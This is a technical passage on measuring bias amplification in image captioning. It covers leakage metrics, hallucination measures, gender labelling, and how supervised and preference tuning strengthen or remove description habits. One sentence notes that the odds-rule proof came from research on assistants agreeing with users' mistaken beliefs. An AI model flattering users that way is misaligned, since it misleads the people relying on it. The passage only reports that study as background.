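*Leakage for Image Captioning* (LIC) applies the classifier idea to whole sentences. As Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022), in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning*, designed it, the procedure first replaces every gender word with a blank, in both the human and the model's captions. One classifier then learns to guess the gender from the blanked human captions, and another learns to do it from the model's. The score for the model's captions is

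$$\text{LIC}_M=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum s_a(\hat y)\,\mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat y)=a\big]$$

where $\hat y$ is a blanked caption, $a$ is the person's gender and $s_a$ is the classifier's confidence in that gender. A correct guess at 90% confidence adds 0.9, and a wrong guess adds nothing. $\text{LIC}_D$ is the same for human captions, and the amplification is $\text{LIC}=\text{LIC}_M-\text{LIC}_D$. Captions with no trace of gender score 25 out of 100 and not 50, because a guesser with nothing to go on is right half the time, at 50% confidence.

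People use a wider vocabulary than captioning models do, which gives the first classifier extra clues. LIC deals with this by replacing each human word that the model never uses with a marker for an unknown word, but "changing a tire" and "changing a diaper" can then become the same caption. When other researchers instead substituted the nearest word from the model's vocabulary, the human captions' score rose by about 3 points on average, which is large given that published LIC scores for gender mostly run from 4 to 12.

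LIC also depends on the sentence encoder, the part of the classifier that turns a caption into numbers. The captioning model NIC scores +3.7 (amplifying gender bias) with an LSTM, an older type of neural network, but −0.8 (reducing it) with BERT, a pre-trained language model. However, *Reproducibility Study of “Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning”* reran the original code and supported the claim that LIC is robust to the encoder.

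Across nine captioning models, the LIC scores computed with LSTM and BERT have a correlation of 0.92. The most and least biased models are the same under both, and only NIC's score changes sign. LIC is therefore decent at ranking models but much less reliable for determining whether a particular model amplifies bias at all.

Unlike the older leakage score, LIC does not correct for accuracy. NIC has the lowest LIC of the nine models but the highest gender error, at 14.3%. Oscar, a better model, has the lowest gender error (1.4%) and the second-highest LIC (9.2). One possible reason is that poor captions are less closely related to the photograph and so reveal less about who is in it. If preference tuning makes captions longer or more accurate, they give a classifier more information, and LIC may rise even if the model stereotypes no more than before.

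### ImageCaptioner²

Bakr, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *ImageCaptioner2*, made two changes to LIC. The judge sees the photograph as well as the caption, with the person blanked out. And the score ignores whether the judge's guess is correct and uses only its confidence in the true gender:

$$B=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum P(a\mid x_m,\text{prompt},I_m),\qquad B_{\text{amp}}=B_{\text{model}}-B_{\text{data}}$$

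Here $x_m$ is the blanked caption and $I_m$ is the blanked image. The judge is itself a captioning model trained to complete the prompt "Therefore, the gender is" with the correct word.

The second change matters more than it sounds. Suppose the judge's confidence in the true gender is 0.80, 0.60, 0.49 and 0.40 for four human captions, and 0.80, 0.60, 0.51 and 0.40 for the model's captions of the same photographs. Almost nothing has changed, but the third guess has gone from wrong to right:

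| Scoring rule | Human captions | Model captions | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses only (leakage) | 50.0 | 75.0 | 25.0 |
| Confidence if correct (LIC) | 35.0 | 47.75 | 12.75 |
| Confidence only (ImageCaptioner²) | 57.25 | 57.75 | 0.5 |

In a test with thousands of captions, many of these jumps cancel out unless most captions are near 50% and all shift slightly in the same direction.

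Bakr and colleagues tested whether LIC or the newer ImageCaptioner² agrees better with people. They generated 1,000 images of people whose gender is impossible to see, had nine models caption them, and asked human judges to guess the gender from the captions. The human results correlated at 0.80 with ImageCaptioner² and 0.54 with LIC. With only nine models, the 95% intervals are roughly 0.3 to 0.96 and −0.2 to 0.9, respectively, so this is weak evidence that ImageCaptioner² is better.

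The main problem with this measure is that it assumes a photograph contains no clues about gender once the person is blanked out, when settings such as kitchens and football pitches can contain strong clues. The subtraction removes some of their effect because both of its terms use the same photographs, but only if the effects of the image and the caption are additive. If the judge's prediction from the image is already nearly certain, even a very stereotyped caption can barely raise the score.

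### DBAC

None of the caption measures so far has a direction. *DPA* (Tokas, Nair and Kerner, 2024) had combined classifiers with direction for plain labels, and the same three researchers then extended the idea to sentences. Directional Bias Amplification in Captioning (DBAC), which Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025), in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*, introduced, begins like LIC, with blanked captions and a classifier. A classifier that guesses gender from a caption estimates the probability of the gender given the activity. For the $A\rightarrow T$ direction one needs the probability of the activity given the gender, and Bayes' rule converts one into the other:

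$$\omega_H=Q_H\cdot\frac{P(t)}{P(a)},\qquad \omega_M=Q_M\cdot\frac{P(\hat t)}{P(a)},\qquad \text{DBAC}_{A\rightarrow T}=\frac{\omega_M-\omega_H}{\omega_M+\omega_H}$$

$Q_H$ and $Q_M$ measure how well the classifiers do on human and model captions. $P(t)$ and $P(\hat t)$ are the activity's frequencies in each set, and $P(a)$ is the share of images with that gender. The published formula adds a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero. The result lies between −1 and 1. For $T\rightarrow A$, the procedure blanks out the activities and objects, and the classifier guesses those instead.

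Suppose the classifiers predict gender correctly from 70% of human captions and 75% of the model's, half of the images show women, and cooking occurs in 5% of human captions but only 4% of the model's. Then $\omega_H=0.70\times0.05/0.5=0.07$ and $\omega_M=0.75\times0.04/0.5=0.06$, so DBAC is −0.01/0.13, or about −0.08. Gender is easier to predict from the model's captions, but the score is negative because the model mentions cooking less often. That may be fair if the model mentions cooking less for women specifically, but the formula gives the same score if the model mentions it less for everyone.

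DBAC passes two sensible tests. In the first, Nair and colleagues put together human captions in which men and women appear equally often with beds, frisbees and umbrellas, but with different verbs, such as more men lying on the bed and more women sitting on it. Measures that count only labels found no bias. As the researchers increased the difference in verbs in four steps, DBAC's score for the human captions rose from 0.64 to 0.89. LIC also detected a bias, but its score fell from 0.65 to 0.60, stayed there, and then rose to 0.72. In the second test, they progressively blanked out the people in images given to the captioning model BLIP, which should increase $T\rightarrow A$. DBAC (times 100) rose from 10 to 33, while LIC fell from 11 to almost zero.

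The paper's claim that users can pick any encoder is much less convincing. It rests on the coefficient of variation, the spread of the scores divided by their average. LIC scores in that experiment average close to zero, and dividing by a number that small makes even a small spread look large. More importantly, the appendix gives gender scores for 13 captioning models, measured with encoders trained from scratch and with pre-trained ones. For six of the models, including LLaVA and Florence, the two kinds of encoder give scores with different signs. The scores for BLIP and Att2In also change sign between two of the paper's tables.

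To make Bayes' rule usable, Nair and colleagues assume that only the object or activity word in a blanked caption matters. They point out that the score can be too high or too low if other words carry bias. This further limits the score's use for description habits, which can show up in words such as "scolded", "boss" and "stern".

### Objects, jobs and motives

Researchers who want to know whether a model makes things up usually turn to CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance). It has two versions, which Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined as

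$$\text{CHAIR}_i=\frac{\text{objects mentioned that are not in the image}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s=\frac{\text{captions with at least one such object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" for a photograph with no bench. One of the three objects the caption mentions is absent from the photograph, so $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is 0.33, and $\text{CHAIR}_s$ for this single caption is 1. CHAIR is still used, for example in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026), which applies it to models told to describe an image in detail.

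CHAIR covers 80 kinds of object, including people. Its word list counts "player" as "person", so a caption that guesses someone's profession scores zero for hallucination if the photograph contains a person. "A boss talks to a worker" passes just as "A man and a woman talk" does. Motives and family ties aren't objects, so CHAIR doesn't check them. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates objects that are definitely not in the image from objects that nobody can verify from it. Most unwarranted inferences resemble the second kind, but a rule that compares words with a list of objects can only classify an object as present or absent.

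CHAIR also counts an object as real if the human captions mention it, so it doesn't penalize a model for mentioning a coffee table that the object labels leave out. But an object that caption writers made up also counts as correct when the model repeats it.

### Whose gender?

All the gender measures require labeling people as men or women, but the people in the photographs didn't report their own gender. In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao and colleagues inferred gender from the COCO captions. They labeled an image as showing a man if at least one caption said "man" and none said "woman", and the reverse for women. They dropped images whose captions mentioned both. The labels are therefore binary and based on how people looked to crowdworkers.

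When gender labels are taken from the captions, an image whose five writers all say "surfer" without mentioning gender gets no label and drops out of the analysis. Harrison and colleagues found that people name the gender of male athletes less often than that of female ones, so the missing images probably show men more often than women. The habit being studied therefore affects which images are in the test set. Having other people label the images by looking at them avoids this problem, but their labels are still guesses from appearance, as are labels for race.

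### The choice of baseline

As with the guessed jobs earlier, whether a gender bias counts as amplified can depend on the baseline. Suppose that among human captions that mention cooking and include a gender word, 66% describe a woman cooking. The figure is 80% for the SFT model's captions and 74% after preference tuning. Preference tuning has then reduced the bias relative to the SFT model, though it is still larger than in the human captions.

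| Baseline | SFT model (80%) | Tuned model (74%) |
|---|---|---|
| Human captions (66%) | +14 points | +8 points |
| Previous stage, the SFT model (80%) | – | −6 points |
| Equal shares (50%) | +30 points | +24 points |

The tuned model amplifies the bias in its training data by 8 points, because SFT added 14 points and preference tuning removed 6. Someone who tests only the finished model may well blame preference tuning for the increase. Reporting only the 6-point reduction is also misleading, because it leaves out that the finished model is still more stereotyped than its training examples.

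A model that scores zero can still be unfair. *Fairness and Bias Mitigation in Computer Vision* (2024) notes that removing amplification only brings the bias back to the level of the training set.

Wang and Russakovsky show that the choice of baseline can change whether a model appears to amplify bias. They had a language model fill in pronouns for people in various occupations and compared the same outputs with several baselines. The $T\rightarrow A$ amplification was +0.137 relative to equal use of "he" and "she", +0.037 relative to the text of Wikipedia, and −0.125 relative to American labour statistics. They don't think the negative figure means the model is unbiased, since it still favoured "he" overall.

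Unwarranted inferences can also be measured against a baseline of zero, without training data. The image supports none of them, so the share of captions that contain one is informative however often the human writers guessed. For marking, the equivalent baseline is mentioning the trait equally often for every group.

### Testing a preference stage

The studies behind these measures mostly compare finished captioning models with human captions. To isolate what preference tuning does, a test has to hold everything else still. A reasonable protocol looks like this:

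1. Choose the images before looking at any outputs, and keep them out of both training stages. Include enough people from each group in similar settings to measure marking. Collect several human captions for each image, under the same instructions as the training captions.

2. Save the model before SFT, after SFT, and at several points during preference tuning, ideally at more than one optimisation pressure. If the developer uses best-of-N, treat the selection as a stage of its own and compare it with ordinary outputs from the same model.

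3. Give every checkpoint the same images, the same prompt, the same length limit and the same decoding method, meaning the rule for choosing words from the model's probabilities. Decoding alone can move a score. Rohrbach and colleagues had one model write captions by always taking the likeliest next word, and 10.8% of them contained an absent object. When the same model kept five candidate captions going at once, the figure was 12.2%.

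4. Mix the human captions with those from all checkpoints, hide where each came from, and have at least two people label the unwarranted inferences while looking at the image. They should ask whether an equally ordinary situation could have produced the same picture. Have them record the type of inference and whom it concerns, and report how often they agree.

5. Compute the change from the human captions and the change from the previous stage, and give both. For gender and activities, give both directions as well. Report raw counts next to percentages: if the tuned model writes "person" most of the time, 74% might mean 111 women out of 150 gendered captions, where the SFT model had 400 out of 500.

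6. Use LIC or DBAC as a supplement, with several encoders, and treat a change of sign between encoders as an unclear result. The human term in LIC cancels when one subtracts the SFT model's score from the tuned model's, but only if all the captions go through the same vocabulary replacement. Check caption length and accuracy too, since either can move the score.

7. Put a confidence interval on every change, by resampling the images many times and recomputing it. If each model wrote 200 gendered cooking captions, the drop from 80% to 74% would come with a margin of about 8 points either way, so it could easily be chance. With 2,000 captions each, the margin would be under 3 points.

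Resampling the test images shows how much a result depends on which images were chosen, but not how much it would change if the model were trained again. Wang and Russakovsky trained the same image classifiers five times and found that accuracy barely changed, while bias amplification varied so much that they couldn't rank the classifiers by it. They also looked at 48 recent fairness papers and found that 25 gave no error bars. Repeating preference tuning with several random seeds is expensive for a large model, and a developer who can afford only one run can report what happened to that model but not what the method does in general.

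## What supervised training keeps, drops and strengthens

Captioning models overuse some common patterns from their training captions and drop many rare ones. A model that matched the SFT objective exactly would instead repeat each description habit about as often as the people who wrote the captions. Much of the difference probably comes from decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into words.

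### Cooking, motorcycles and kitchens

The cooking example in the previous section, in which women's share rose from 66% to 84%, has become the standard illustration of amplification. For *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao and colleagues used imSitu, which labels each photograph with an activity and who or what plays each role in it. They kept 212 activities that people perform, with about 60,000 images. Men's share of "serving" fell from 40% in the training set to 12% in the model's labels for new images, while their share of "tuning" rose from 88% to 100%.

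These are the most striking cases. The bias grew for 46% of the activities and held steady or shrank for the rest. The average increase was 5 percentage points, or 7 for activities in which one gender already had more than 70% of the images. The model got the activity and the roles right only about 24% of the time, so it often had to guess.

A year later, *Women also Snowboard* reported a similar pattern in full sentences written by a model trained on COCO. For images of people with motorcycles, 40% of human captions used a male word, compared with 81% of the model's. The model got the gender wrong in only 8% of these images, so it must mostly have written "man" where people had used a neutral word such as "person". For images with umbrellas, the share of captions with a female word rose from 40% in the human captions to 64% in the model's.

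For kitchens, however, the model's captions shifted away from the stereotype. Human captions of kitchens had 95 with female words for every 100 with male words, while the model's had 59. This set of images has about three times as many men as women, and that imbalance seems to have outweighed the link between women and kitchens.

The model took many of its cues about gender from the surroundings. When the researchers blanked out the person, it still wrote male words more than three times as often as female ones. They also covered one part of each image at a time to find which part most affected the word "man" or "woman". That part was on the person in 43% of cases, compared with 21% for a spot picked at random. The training captions already contained some guesses, since COCO's writers sometimes named a gender that the photograph didn't show, for example by calling a bundled-up snowboarder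 a man.

Training on equal numbers of men and women reduced the share of women whom the model called men only from 34.1% to 33.8%, possibly because equal totals leave the links between gender and particular objects in place. A method called Equalizer penalises the model for favouring either gender when the person is blanked out, and rewards confident gender predictions when the person is visible. It cut the error for women to 13%, partly because the model wrote more neutral words. But *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* later found that Equalizer amplified gender bias when bias was measured over the whole caption, so the words around "man" and "woman" were still biased.

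### How a majority becomes a rule

A model that has learned the right probabilities can still amplify a bias. Suppose that 66% of the cooks in the training photographs are women. Given a new photograph of someone cooking, an ideal model combines this share with what it can see:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{woman}\mid\text{image})}{P(\text{man}\mid\text{image})}=\log\frac{0.66}{0.34}+e$$

Here $e$ is the visual evidence, which is positive if the cook looks more like the women in the training data, negative if the cook looks more like the men, and close to zero if the cook's back is to the camera. A program that always picks the most likely word writes "woman" whenever the total is above zero. The first term is about +0.66, so the program still writes "woman" when there is only weak evidence that the cook is a man.

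The table shows how often such a program would write "woman", assuming that the evidence follows a bell curve across photographs. The percentages in the headings are how often the evidence alone would give the right gender if men and women were equally common.

| Women among the cooks | Good evidence (84%) | Fair evidence (69%) | Poor evidence (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 56% | 59% | 66% |
| 66% | 69% | 77% | 91% |
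| 80% | 84% | 94% | almost 100% |

These calculated figures match the measured 2017 results in two ways. First, the measured rise from 66% to 84% falls between the last two columns, which is plausible for a weak model. Second, with fair evidence, a large majority grows by more percentage points than a small one, because a slight visual hint can overturn a split of 55 to 45 but not one of 80 to 20.

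If the program instead drew each word at random according to the model's probabilities, "woman" would appear 66% of the time in every column of the middle row. So decoding causes some of what looks like an effect of SFT, and a developer can reduce that part without retraining. Zhao and colleagues adjusted their model's scores so that men's share of each activity stayed, where possible, within 5 points of their share in the training data. This cut the average amplification for activities by 40%, and accuracy fell only from 24.1% to 24.0%. But the method has to process the whole set of test images together, so it doesn't suit a system that captions one photograph at a time.

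Guessed jobs are a harder case, because nothing in the picture shows whether the guess is right. Training can remove a guess or make the program repeat it every time, depending on how many writers would make it for that kind of picture. If three in ten would write "boss", five "man" and two "person", a program that picks the most likely word never writes "boss". But if six in ten would write "boss", it always does.

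### What disappears

Captioning systems can lose most of the kinds of modifiers that people use to describe other people. In *How do image description systems describe people?*, van Miltenburg (2020) sorted these modifiers into 40 kinds, such as words for height, mood or hair colour, and looked for them in the output of nine systems. All nine were trained on COCO and captioned the same 40,504 images. Seven used five kinds or fewer, and none used more than 13. Among almost 133,000 labels for people, 26 kinds never appeared.

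Training may not have removed all 26 kinds, because some may have been rare in the COCO captions to begin with. The list of 40 comes from human descriptions in two other image datasets, Flickr30K and Visual Genome. Still, the training method seems to matter, because the system with 13 kinds used a generative adversarial network. In this method, a second network is trained to distinguish the system's captions from human ones, so a system that always chooses the safest wording is easy to detect.

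The systems used the remaining modifiers unevenly. They mentioned hair colour only for women, and attractiveness almost only for women and children. After training, mentions of ethnicity were rare, but the one system that made them did so only for Asian people, a bias that a word count alone would miss.

Supervised training preserved nouns much better than adjectives. All nine systems used nouns for family relationships and jobs, two of the most common subjects of unwarranted inference. The study did not check whether the images supported those nouns.

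### Gender and absent people in newer models

Newer models rarely get the gender wrong in captions of clear photographs. In *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026) tested six vision-language models, which take images and text as input, on COCO photographs that each show one person. The error rates for men and women differed by less than 2 points for every model.

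The same six models did much worse when they had to choose a pronoun. Given a photograph of a doctor with a patient and an opening such as "The doctor and", a model had to assign a higher probability to either "his" or "her". On photographs of two people, the gender gap ranged from 3 to 45 points, with MiniCPM making more mistakes about women and Phi-3.5 making more about men. The caption test counts "person" as correct, while the pronoun test doesn't allow a neutral answer, so a model can look fair on the caption test just by avoiding gendered words.

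MiniCPM's preference was also easy to reverse. On photographs of one person, its error rate was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. After eight example pictures that showed only women, the error rate was 27.2 points higher for men.

Even the most recent systems often make a more general kind of guess, mentioning people when a picture shows none. In *NOBODY Was There*, Madinei, Wen and Eckstein (2026) collected captions for 664 pictures with no people in them. They gave people and models the same request for their "best guess" of what might be happening. Human captions mentioned a person in 12.5% of cases, compared with 48.8% for captions from 22 open models. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon each mentioned one in more than half.

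In the typical caption, "someone" or "a person" is doing whatever the objects suggest, such as preparing a meal. Models mentioned people far more often for scenes with tableware, tools or devices than for scenes with animals or plants, whereas how often humans mentioned people didn't depend on the objects. As in the cooking result, a common association seems to have become almost a rule.

But these models are trained well beyond SFT, so we can't tell from the study which stage is responsible. Madinei and colleagues suggest instead that the training data may contain too many pictures taken from the point of view of someone using the objects.

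### Captions written by models

Developers increasingly have models write the training captions, partly because models write longer ones. These captions still contain the habits of human caption writers. One of COCO's human captions reads "A girl is sitting at a table set with sandwiches and milk." The model-written version is a long paragraph that says a man on a couch in the background "suggests a family setting". Van Miltenburg's list of inferences from Flickr30K has a category for this kind of guess.

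That pair of captions comes from *From Descriptive Richness to Bias* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2024), which compared the original human captions for the COCO training images with three machine-generated sets. For ShareGPT4V, GPT-4 with vision wrote new descriptions. For FuseCap, ChatGPT combined the original captions with the output of object detectors and other vision tools, and for CapsFusion it combined them with captions from the model BLIP. The researchers measured the bias in each of the four sets (the upstream analysis), then fine-tuned a copy of BLIP on each set and measured the bias in the captions each copy wrote for other COCO images (the downstream analysis).

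The table gives two of their measures, both multiplied by 100. LIC is the classifier score from the previous section. Recall disparity is the gap between pictures of men and pictures of women in how often captions mention an object that is in the picture, averaged over all objects.

| Training captions | LIC, captions | LIC, trained model | Recall disparity, captions | Recall disparity, trained model |
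|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 0 | 5.5 | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| CapsFusion | 1.2 | 6.3 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| FuseCap | 14.3 | 17.3 | 9.9 | 16.3 |
| ShareGPT4V | 17.4 | 14.3 | 24.9 | 30.5 |

The zero for COCO doesn't mean that the human captions are free of bias. Compared with themselves, they score zero by construction.

Training increased recall disparity in all four cases, most for FuseCap and ShareGPT4V. LIC also rose in three of the four, but it fell by 3.1 for the model trained on ShareGPT4V. Hirota and colleagues don't explain the fall. BLIP may have been unable to reproduce all the detail in captions averaging 166 words or word pieces, and some of the lost detail may have revealed the person's gender.

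The choice of captions affected bias more than training did. The bias score, LIC, ranged from 0 to 17.4 across the four sets of captions, while training on them changed it by −3.1 to +5.5. A developer who replaces human captions with FuseCap's starts with far more bias than supervised fine-tuning would normally add.

Hirota and colleagues conclude that more descriptive captions are more biased, and report an almost perfect correlation between LIC and the share of objects mentioned. That correlation comes from four sets of captions, and longer captions can raise LIC by themselves. But the model trained on FuseCap has a higher LIC than the one trained on ShareGPT4V, even though its captions are about a quarter as long, so length can't be the whole explanation.

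A large recall disparity doesn't have to follow a stereotype either. ShareGPT4V's captions mentioned handbags more often for pictures of men than of women, perhaps because a man with a handbag seems worth mentioning.

The same experiment shows rare words disappearing while common ones spread. The human COCO captions contain 12,834 different words, and the model trained on them used 3,312, though some of that difference is because the set of human captions is larger. Yet the model mentioned 45.7% of the labelled objects in each picture, slightly more than the 42.6% that people mentioned. Those objects belong to just 80 common categories, such as cars and umbrellas.

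### Where the reliance on text begins

Vision-language models usually train on images in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to match many pictures with short texts. In visual instruction tuning, a form of SFT, it learns to reproduce good answers to requests about pictures. Chen and Li (2026), in *Language Bias in LVLMs*, found that models rely little on text patterns after pre-training and learn to rely on them during instruction tuning.

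They followed two quantities while they trained LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model:

$$R=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,v)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,v)},\qquad B=\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $v$ is the image, $x$ is the written request, $y$ is the example answer, and $\pi_0$ is the model before instruction tuning. $R$ measures how much the model has improved at predicting the answer when given the image, and $B$ measures the same improvement without the image. $R$ and $B$ were almost identical throughout training.

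The difference $R-B$ is the change in how much the image helps the model predict the answer. If it stays near zero, the model has become better at producing the kind of answer that usually follows such a request, but the image helps it no more than before. The new skill then consists largely of text patterns, such as "a man in a suit is talking to his employee", although the model may still use the image in ways it learned in pre-training.

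Chen and Li then added a penalty on the size of $B$ to the training loss. This reduced errors only slightly on automated tests. The share of answers with an error fell from 59% to 57% on one test, and the share of descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 54.7% to 52.2% on another. The reduction should have been substantial if learned text patterns were the main reason that models describe things that aren't there. Human annotators who checked descriptions of 100 COCO images found a clearer improvement in several kinds of error, including wrong actions and relations. Chen and Li argue that automated tests miss errors of this kind, which is true of tests based on lists of objects. Neither the automated tests nor the human check specifically measured errors about jobs, family ties or ethnicity.

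### Telling caption writers not to guess

Several recent projects try to keep guesses out of training captions with stricter instructions. The prompt for model-written video captions in *AnyCap Project* (2025) limits them to what is directly visible, with no assumptions or inferences. *SeFi-Image* (2026) applies a similar rule to captions for training an image generator, and uses wording such as "at least N" where the exact number is uncertain. In *DualFact+* (2026), human writers describing instructional videos must leave out goals they can only infer.

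Many datasets lack such rules. In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined eight widely used video datasets and found that seven had no detailed policy on what to describe. They spent a year writing one with more than 100 film-makers and other video professionals. It covers only what a viewer can observe, so it excludes words like "inspiring". In human evaluations, the new guidelines made captions more consistent and more complete, but such captions don't necessarily contain fewer guesses.

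Other projects want writers to make inferences. *JEEM* (2025), a dataset in four Arabic dialects, lets writers use their background knowledge to explain where a photograph could have been taken or whether the food in it is special. Banning inference would remove much of what makes such captions useful.

Flickr30K's writers guessed even though they were told not to make assumptions. Models follow instructions more consistently than crowdworkers do, but not perfectly. Madinei and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model, not to mention people or animals unless they were visible. The share of its captions that mentioned an absent person fell from 64.8% to 45.2%, still more than three times the rate for humans who were given no such instruction. If a developer used this model to write training captions for similar pictures, nearly half the captions would still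 mention someone who wasn't there, and the next model would learn to do the same.

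## When preference tuning strengthens, keeps or removes a habit

Preference tuning makes a habit more common if captions with the habit tend to get higher rewards than captions without it, and less common if they tend to get lower rewards. Shapira and colleagues worked out the exact condition while studying why assistants agree with users' mistaken beliefs. Their proof isn't specific to agreement, so it also applies to the habit of guessing a person's job in a caption.

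The proof starts from the ideal solution introduced earlier, now with its constant $Z$ filled in (λ is what Shapira and colleagues call β):

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\lambda r(x,y)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{\lambda r(x,y)}\big]$$

$Z$ is the average of the weight $e^{\lambda r}$ over the reference model's captions for that photograph. A caption therefore becomes more likely if its weight is above $Z$ and less likely if it is below.

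Now let $g$ be 1 for captions that show the habit and 0 for all others. The share of captions with the habit is the average of $g$, which tuning changes from $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$ to $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,e^{\lambda r}]/Z$. The difference between the two is

$$\text{share after}-\text{share before}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{ref}}\big(g,\;e^{\lambda r}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is positive if captions with the habit have a higher average weight than the rest, and negative if they have a lower one. Since $Z$ is always positive, the sign of the covariance alone determines whether the habit grows or shrinks.

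It doesn't matter why the rewards differ. Suppose raters don't care about guessed jobs but like lively sentences, and most of the SFT model's lively captions happen to mention a boss. Captions that mention a boss then have a higher average weight, so the guess becomes more common.

### The odds rule

The result is simplest when the reward depends only on the habit, so that all captions with a guessed job get one score and all captions without one get another. If $p$ is the share of captions with the habit before tuning, $p'$ the share afterwards and $\Delta$ the reward gap, then

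$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot e^{\lambda\Delta}$$

The new odds are the old odds times $e^{\lambda\Delta}$. If raters favour the habit in a share $\alpha$ of mixed pairs, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a gap of $\Delta = \log\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$, so the multiplier is $\big(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\big)^{\lambda}$. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, give the same rule for any two outputs of a text model.

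Suppose the SFT model guesses a job in 30% of its captions for an office photograph, which is odds of 0.43. If raters choose the caption with the guess in 60% of mixed pairs, the gap is log 1.5, or about 0.41. At λ = 5, tuning multiplies the odds by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The new odds are 3.25, so the model now guesses a job in about 76% of its captions. If raters choose the guess in only 40% of mixed pairs, tuning divides the odds by 7.6 instead, and the share falls to about 5%.

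At 50%, where raters are indifferent to the habit, the multiplier is 1 and the habit stays at 30%, however strong the pressure. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) make the same point about individual outputs in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. If two outputs earn the same reward, weakening the penalty does not change the ratio of their probabilities.

This table shows where a 30% habit ends up:

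| Raters favour the guess in | λ = 1 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% of mixed pairs | 22% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 45% | 26% | 14% | 5% |
| 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 55% | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| 60% | 39% | 76% | 96% |

At λ = 10, the difference between 45% and 55% of raters is the difference between a habit that nearly disappears and one that takes over. Measuring the raters' lean to within 5 points takes about 400 mixed pairs, so a small pilot study can easily get the direction wrong. (Which way raters actually lean is an empirical question. One suspicion is that they favour typical, familiar text.)

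Under the odds rule, preference tuning can make marking rarer while slightly increasing the ratio between groups. Suppose the SFT model mentions ethnicity in 1% of captions for white babies and 11% for black babies, roughly the shares of Flickr30K photographs with a marked caption. If raters mildly dislike such mentions for both groups, choosing them in 40% of mixed pairs, then at λ = 5 the shares fall to 0.13% and 1.6%. Mentions are then 12 times as common for black babies as for white babies, up from 11 times. If raters mildly like such mentions, the shares rise to 7% and 48%.

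Preference tuning can remove marking only if the same word earns different rewards depending on the group being described. Raters are unlikely to produce such rewards on purpose, because they compare two captions of one photograph and never see how the model describes people in other photographs.

### Habits that nearly every caption shows

For a habit that a caption either shows or doesn't, Shapira and colleagues rewrite the covariance result as

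$$p'-p=\frac{p(1-p)\,(m_1-m_0)}{Z}$$

where $m_1$ is the average weight of captions with the habit and $m_0$ that of captions without it. The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.21 for a 30% habit but only about 0.01 for a 99% habit. The next table applies the odds rule at λ = 5 to habits of different sizes.

| Share before tuning | Random pairs that are mixed | Share after, if raters favour the guess in 60% | Share after, if they favour it in 40% |
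|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18% | 46% | 1% |
| 30% | 42% | 76% | 5% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 90% | 18% | 99% | 54% |
| 99% | 2% | 99.9% | 93% |

Raters with the same dislike of guessing cut a 30% habit to 5% but a 99% habit only to 93%. Shapira and colleagues conclude that tuning barely changes a behaviour the reference model is already nearly certain about. This is right at low pressure, but at λ = 10 the same raters would cut the 99% habit to 63%, because $Z$ shrinks along with the weights of the captions that make up most of it. In theory, enough pressure removes any habit that raters dislike, provided the reference model sometimes writes a caption without it.

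In practice, the comparisons may contain too little evidence, a problem the theory avoids by assuming there are unlimited comparisons. Two captions drawn at random from the model form a mixed pair with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is 42% for a 30% habit and about 2% for a 99% habit. If a developer has 1,000 comparisons of captions for office photographs, a 99% habit gives only about 20 mixed pairs. Even if raters in general choose the plain caption 60% of the time, there is about one chance in eight that most of those 20 choices favour the guess, and nearly as large a chance of a tie. The reward model also has to separate the effect of the guess from the effects of length, grammar and other differences between the captions. A 30% habit would give about 420 mixed pairs, and a misleading majority would be very unlikely.

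These calculations hold for one photograph at a time. A model that guesses a job in 30% of its captions overall might do so 30% of the time for every photograph, or it might always guess for 30% of the photographs and never for the rest. An all-or-nothing model never produces a mixed pair, and exact tuning would leave its habit unchanged. Settings that favour the most likely words push a model towards this all-or-nothing pattern. A developer who wants raters to see some plain captions should therefore either have the model choose its words more randomly when it writes captions for comparison, or add plain captions written by someone else.

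### When most raters favour the habit but the reward doesn't

Real captions with the same habit get different scores, so the raters' preference has to be averaged somehow. Shapira and colleagues use the mixed-pair statistic:

$$B=\mathbb{E}_{\text{mixed pairs}}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

Here $P$ is the probability that a rater chooses the caption with the habit over the one without it. If raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, $B$ equals the reward gap.

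$B$ averages log-odds, not wins, so a habit can win most comparisons and still have a negative reward gap. Suppose nine in ten guesses are mild, such as "boss", and beat plain captions 60% of the time. The tenth is insulting and beats them only 1% of the time. Guesses then win 54% of mixed pairs. But the log-odds are +0.4 for a 60% win rate and −4.6 for a 1% win rate, so the weighted average is −0.09.

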